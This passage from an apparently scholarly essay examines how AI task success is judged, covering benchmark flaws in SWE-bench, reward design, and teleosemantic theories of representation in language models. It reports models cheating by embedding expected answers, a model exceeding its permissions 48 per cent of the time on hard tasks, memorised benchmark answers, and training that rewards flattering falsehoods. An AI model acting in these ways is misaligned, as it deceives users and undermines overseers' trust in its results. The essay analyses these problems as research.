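METR's usual rule is right for someone who wants to give the model a long job and use the result, because a program that passes the tests only because it contains the expected answers is useless to her. A security engineer looking for holes in the test environment might count the same run as a success. The rule therefore supports the view that the intentions of the people who set the task determine what counts as success. But it also requires them to have made those intentions clear. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

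OpenAI tests whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the company's own results for its own product. The idea behind the test is sound, though, because a model that stops and reports that a task is impossible has done what a reasonable user would want, yet would get no credit if only finished tasks counted.

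In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more generally that METR's measure uses only tasks a computer can score. METR acknowledges that this makes the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible judgement, which users' requests often require. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. That goes too far, since a computer can check the results of some useful work, but success on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to success on vaguer ones.

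### Tests that reject correct work

Even an automatic test may not measure what its designers think it does. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. Each problem is a reported fault that somebody on the project later fixed. A model receives the report and the faulty code, but not the tests. Its repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that already did.

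OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, which an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the problem description didn't mention. One project had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

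These flaws limit the score a model can expect if it hasn't seen the answers. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score on the full set would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. But models can sometimes pass flawed problems because they have seen the answers. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a particular new setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software's later release notes. The model's repair passed the tests, but a sensible repair by someone who had read only the description would have failed.

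OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The higher rate means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks, though some of those repairs may still have been good. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models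 copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI explains that the projects' programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change. The tests did that well enough, but problems began when other people used them to judge every possible repair, much as the two-bitser's problems began when someone moved it to Panama. The view that present contribution sets the standard explains this best. A test that requires the name "get_annotation" helps the original project's programmers confirm that their own repair works, but in a benchmark the same test has to separate good repairs from bad ones, and it does so badly.

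### How finely to describe a goal

Researchers who want to detect unknown goals in AI systems can't look them up in a brief or ask a user. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method of detecting them can be objective. Some methods measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal. But if there is no cheese in a maze, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than a mouse that wanders at random. Such a measure can give both mice a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the best possible score. The same problem arises in McGregor's doom environment, where every policy is optimal.

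Other methods rely on the system's internal activity. Researchers train a second program to recognise the internal activity of systems that have goals, using examples they have chosen. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the result depends on what the researchers counted as having a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument applies to both methods. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. We can always make a description of its goal more specific by adding another condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit many such descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system. This supports the view that an observer's description sets the standard.

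The argument is weaker where someone can run another experiment. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fitted everything the CoinRun agent had done until Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, after which only one still fitted. No series of experiments will rule out every more specific goal, but scientists have the same difficulty with any hypothesis. The observer's choice matters most when two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation, because no experiment could then distinguish them.

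### Different rewards for the same goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain when two such descriptions express the same goal. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of a sentence, and semantics, its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the syntax of a goal is the reward, a set of numbers. Its meaning is a preference among policies, so two rewards express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order. Langosco and colleagues gave ten points for the coin and Armstrong and colleagues gave one, but these rewards differ only in syntax. A reward for reaching the end of the level would rank policies almost identically to a coin reward on the original training levels, but it has a different meaning once the coin can be elsewhere.

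A small change in rewards can accidentally change the goal they express. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. She could collect endless rewards by alternating slow and fast days. If she also penalises herself equally for getting slower, the rewards and penalties cancel out over each cycle and no longer distract her from the marathon.

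Some goals can't be expressed by a simple reward at all. Abel and Ho discuss a proof of this from 2021, for rewards that depend only on the present situation and not on what happened earlier. A made-up case shows how it can happen. A robot repaints two rooms in turn, always using red or blue. Its owner doesn't mind which colour it uses, as long as both rooms match. The robot chooses a colour by looking only at which room it is in, and its reward depends only on that room and colour. Let *A* and *B* be the total rewards from the two rooms. Then

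(*A*red + *B*red) + (*A*blue + *B*blue) = (*A*red + *B*blue) + (*A*blue + *B*red)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The left side adds up the two matching policies and the right side the two that don't match. If both matching policies scored higher than both of the others, the left side would have to be larger, which is impossible. The designers could solve the problem by letting the reward depend on the colour of the other room as well. Without that, the training objective can't capture what the owner wants, however carefully they choose the numbers.

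Abel and Ho's distinction leaves open whose preference counts. If the owner's preference counts, the account fits the view that users set the standard, and the robot with mismatched rooms has failed. If a theorist infers the preference from the robot's behavior, the account fits the observer's view, and the same rooms may be exactly the robot's goal.

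## Whether training gives a model's internal states something to represent

The CoinRun agent's critic seems to have been wrong about where the reward was. On a teleosemantic theory, whether it really was wrong depends on whether training can give functions to the parts of a system.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *weights* are stored numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are temporary lists of numbers that it computes from the weights and the input text. If anything in the model represents Poland, for example, it is probably a pattern of activation.

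Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether such lists of numbers are ever about dogs, uranium or rainstorms if the model has learned only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason for doubt in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and seems unable to represent one.

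### Training as selection

Teleosemantics offers a reply to this doubt, because it looks for content in a state's history. The argument has four steps:

1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights according to their effect on a score.
2. The model therefore has its present weights because of what such weights did for the score.
3. On the selection view, an effect that explains in this way why something is there is its function.
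4. If some weights improved the score by producing an activation that carried information about Poland, that activation has the function of carrying this information. It is in error if it occurs when the text is about Portugal.

Training selects a model's weights, but the argument's conclusion is about activations, which the model computes anew for each text. An activation could get its function from the weights, just as a new pattern on Millikan's chameleon gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

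Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must have a suitable causal or informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning as selection, so the history can take place within a single system, whereas Neander's definition requires generations of organisms. Dretske had already allowed learning to supply functions, so counting it as selection departs only modestly from the tradition.

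Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the theory achieves in that case. One answer is that it would let us say when an internal state is wrong, whether or not the model understands.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection more directly, with optimisation taking the place of reproduction. Traits that make an organism fitter tend to persist, and so do weights that reduce the model's prediction errors. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the function of a set of weights is whatever it did to reduce those errors. They treat a history of selection as only one of five conditions philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models meet all five.

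Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, move furthest from biology. In their imaginary example, a program called SmartCredit gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank then refuses her a mortgage. Programmers had trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With different data, the same network could have learned to guess people's politics. Cappelen and Dever suggest that SmartCredit can apply the property "high risk" to Lucie because one of its states has the function of producing judgements that guide action.

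They leave open where that function comes from. It might be the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the program's equivalent of survival, or the combined goals of the people and the program. Only survival resembles what natural selection favours, and the appeal to designers is the intention view. The choice could affect whether Lucie's score is right. Suppose she is a safe borrower, but the old assessors would also have given her 550. The score is wrong if its function comes from designers who wanted to identify safe borrowers, but right if its function is to do what training rewarded, which was to match the assessors.

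### Probable words and true ones

Language models raise the same problem, since text can be typical without being true. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's account of success to work out which function training gives these models. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped establish the behaviour. By this standard, a frog that catches a pellet has failed, because catching food established the habit of snapping.

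Developers begin with *pre-training*. They give the model part of a text, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so it trains the model to continue text in probable ways even when the probable continuation is false.

Many models are then trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and may be asked to judge how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. They then use its scores to train the language model further. Williams argues that this can select for true answers, because raters reject some answers for being false.

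Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but that for a while few people hear about it and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Given the prompt "The capital city of Poland is", a model that hasn't been retrained also continues with "Warsaw". The answer is now false, but it is still the most probable next word.

Retraining the model on new text wouldn't help. Suppose 95 per cent of people finish the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5 per cent with "Kraków". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of

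−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A model that gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of about 2.85. Pre-training would therefore push a model that had the right answer back towards the wrong one.

Williams thinks human feedback can make truth the standard for a model's representations, but *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that feedback directs them towards what people believe. The table shows how each standard applies when the capital has moved to Kraków but most people still believe it is Warsaw.

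| Training | Standard it sets | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | The most probable next word | Success | Error |
| Human feedback, if truth explains the ratings | A true answer | Error | Success |
| Human feedback, if raters' beliefs explain them | What people believe | Success | Error |

If truth is the standard, "Warsaw" is an error but not a malfunction. The model is doing what worked while Warsaw was the capital, but the capital has since changed. Coin machines would have been in the same position if the Mint had issued a steel quarter.

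Someone who defines function by what a thing currently contributes can ignore how a model was trained. If a company answers geography questions with a model that has only been pre-trained, the wrong answer "Warsaw" is a failure at the model's current job. Researchers who examine a model's internal states often want to explain how it does its current job, so this standard may suit them better than one based on its training.

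An internal state could have the function of tracking the world even if the model's overall function is to predict text. Suppose the text before a prompt about a country's capital suggests that the writer is bad at geography. The model could start from the real capital and then work out a likely mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* instead holds that the internal states of pre-trained models represent only which words occur together.

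### One model without rivals

Natural selection works on populations in which some organisms leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small changes to a single model. It doesn't discard some models and copy others, so one could deny that it selects anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a related worry that mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in the direction that reduces the penalty. They think the difference doesn't matter, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. But their response doesn't explain how there can be selection without rivals. Garson's idea of differential retention fits better, since it was meant to explain how connections in a single brain can have functions.

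Even so, training adjusts weights rather than simply keeping some and discarding others. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.30, and the algorithm calculates that a slightly higher weight would have reduced the penalty on the latest batch of text. It then raises the weight to 0.31. The weight has its new value because of an effect that value *would* have had, while Millikan's definition for copies requires earlier items to have actually had the effect.

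The difference matters less as training goes on. Once a connection does something useful, the algorithm leaves it roughly where it is, because moving it in either direction would increase the penalty. So what the connection does helps to explain why it stays as it is. I think this is enough for a selection view that accepts learning, though it doesn't satisfy Neander's definition. Millikan could also say that the weights derive a function from the intentions of the programmers who set up the training.

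Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a training run as development, like the growth of one organism, and locates selection among whole models, which companies copy, modify and abandon. Whole models do have rivals and copies, but selection among them could also change the functions. If companies keep a model because it does well on benchmarks and pleases its users, then those successes, rather than its success at predicting text, would explain why its successors exist. Dalla Riva doesn't offer a theory of function, and he thinks his assumptions about selection are more plausible for small laboratory models than for the commercial market.

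### Truth or approval

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that developers train models to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure towards truth. If training rewards approval, a model can succeed by telling people flattering falsehoods.

Williams answers that truth helped to cause the approval. But his comparison with the frog can also support the objection. Pellets never helped to establish the frog's habit, whereas a false answer that pleases a rater does earn a reward. Approval therefore seems to correspond to the food, and truth is only a common way of getting approval.

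Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false, and prefer the true one 900 times. "Give the true answer" fits 900 of their choices, while "give the answer that raters prefer" fits all 1,000. "Give the answer that the reward model scores highly" fits the training even better, because the reward model supplies the score that changes the weights.

Williams could reply that a distant cause is still a cause when there is a nearer one. If the raters chose most of those 900 answers because they knew the facts, the facts help explain what the model now does. The bacteria that follow a magnetic field into the sediment raised the same problem, and philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. The reply is strongest for questions that raters can check, such as the capital of Poland. Where they can't tell which answer is true, their choices depend on what sounds convincing,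 and truth may explain very little of what the model does.

### Information that nothing uses

An activation can carry information that the model never uses. Shea gives the example of neurones that differ slightly in colour. Somebody might find a way to match their shades to things in the environment, but no brain process responds to the shades, so they represent nothing.

Researchers often look for information in a model's activations by training a second program, called a *probe*, to predict some fact from them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes then predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might merely have recorded the list of moves, and a good enough probe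 could itself learn the rules and reconstruct the board from that list.

Li and colleagues therefore altered the activation pattern that seemed to stand for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as strong evidence that the model itself uses the pattern.

In another example, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the pattern to produce its answers.

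Such experiments show that a state has effects, but a function also requires that those effects helped the model succeed. Williams therefore asks whether a model's success depends on how well its internal states match what they are supposed to represent. Jack Merullo and colleagues provide part of the evidence for prompts about capitals. They found that models got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to an activation. Adding the same list when a model was about to say "China" could make it say "Beijing". This had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only made the right city more probable.

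The list might reflect which city is the capital of each country, or which city's name tends to occur with the country's name. These may be different cities for Australia and Nigeria, because Sydney and Lagos are probably mentioned more often than the capitals. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them to match the patterns of words instead. The change that improved performance more would show which match the model relies on. Better performance would mean more accurate predictions of text for a model with only pre-training, and more true answers for a model trained on human feedback.

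Nobody had carried out this full comparison when Williams wrote. Chen and colleagues had come closest in 2023. They used probes to find the activations that corresponded to a city's latitude and longitude in two models, then asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away from the right location made the answers much worse, while pushing them towards it made the answers slightly better. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the study should have measured how well they predicted text, not how often their answers were correct. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival explanation from patterns of words.

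### The task-ecologies study

Dalla Riva (2026) works out which facts a perfect predictor of text would have to distinguish. He considers a set of possible states of the world, each of which makes some next words more probable than others. An *encoding* sorts these states into groups and treats all states in a group alike. The *task ecology* is the range of contexts in which the model has to predict a word.

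He proves that the lowest average penalty possible with a given encoding is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

Here *Y* is the next word, *C* the context, *W* the state of the world and *X* the group the encoding puts that state in. *H* is the uncertainty about the next word that remains given the context and the exact state of the world. *I* is the extra penalty for grouping states together. It is zero if and only if states in the same group give the same probabilities for the next word in practically every training context.

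Suppose two states are equally likely. In nine contexts out of ten they make no difference to the next word, but in the tenth one state always leads to "yes" and the other to "no". A predictor that groups them together loses one bit of information in the tenth context, or 0.1 bits on average. If no context distinguished them, it would lose nothing. If Poland changed its capital and everyone went on writing as before, a predictor could be perfect without registering the change.

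A distinction between two states may also disappear if it matters only slightly and simplicity counts. If each bit of detail in the encoding adds a penalty of more than 0.1 bits, it is better to group the two states together.

Later training can make a distinction worth keeping. Dalla Riva measures how strongly a set of tasks separates two states, from zero for no difference upwards. Suppose the original text separates them by 0.01, new training material separates them by 0.41, and a difference has to exceed 0.05 to have any effect. The new material must then make up more than

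(0.05 − 0.01) / (0.41 − 0.01) = 0.1

or a tenth, of the mixture. Human feedback could therefore teach a model distinctions that hardly affect which words are probable, provided that there is enough of it.

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small language models. In one experiment the states of the world were languages, and the texts included translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Models trained on English, French and German made worse predictions in Italian and Finnish. They did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered, and disagreed with each other more.

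Two further experiments used code in Lisp, a programming language with many nested brackets. In one, some of the training examples ended with a marker showing whether the brackets balanced. As the share of examples with markers rose from none to all, the penalty for errors in predicting the marker in new examples fell from 25.6 to 0.19. But the markers meant that the models were trained on exactly the task used to test them.

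The other experiment avoided this by leaving out the markers and varying how much of the training code had its brackets. Dalla Riva measured how much more predictable balanced code was to the models than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. The models had learned something about correct code from predicting text, even though no code was labelled as correct.

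Dalla Riva also simulated selection among models, making those that did better on this test more likely to become parents of the next generation. Over 25 generations, the average share of training code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This shows that selection among models can favour training that teaches a useful distinction. It is little evidence of whether companies select models in this way, because he wrote the selection rule himself.

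The theorem describes the best possible predictor, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training will produce one. He also defines a model as representing a difference between states of the world when those states lead it to make different predictions. This definition excludes information that the model never uses, but it doesn't identify any internal state whose function is to represent something. He acknowledges that a model can make every distinction its tasks require and still mislead people.

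The experiments also do little to address Bender and Koller's doubt. Languages and brackets are features of text, so even the octopus could learn to tell balanced code from shuffled code by listening to the cable. We would learn more from a test with Polish cities, if the researchers could separate what is true of the cities from what people usually write about them.
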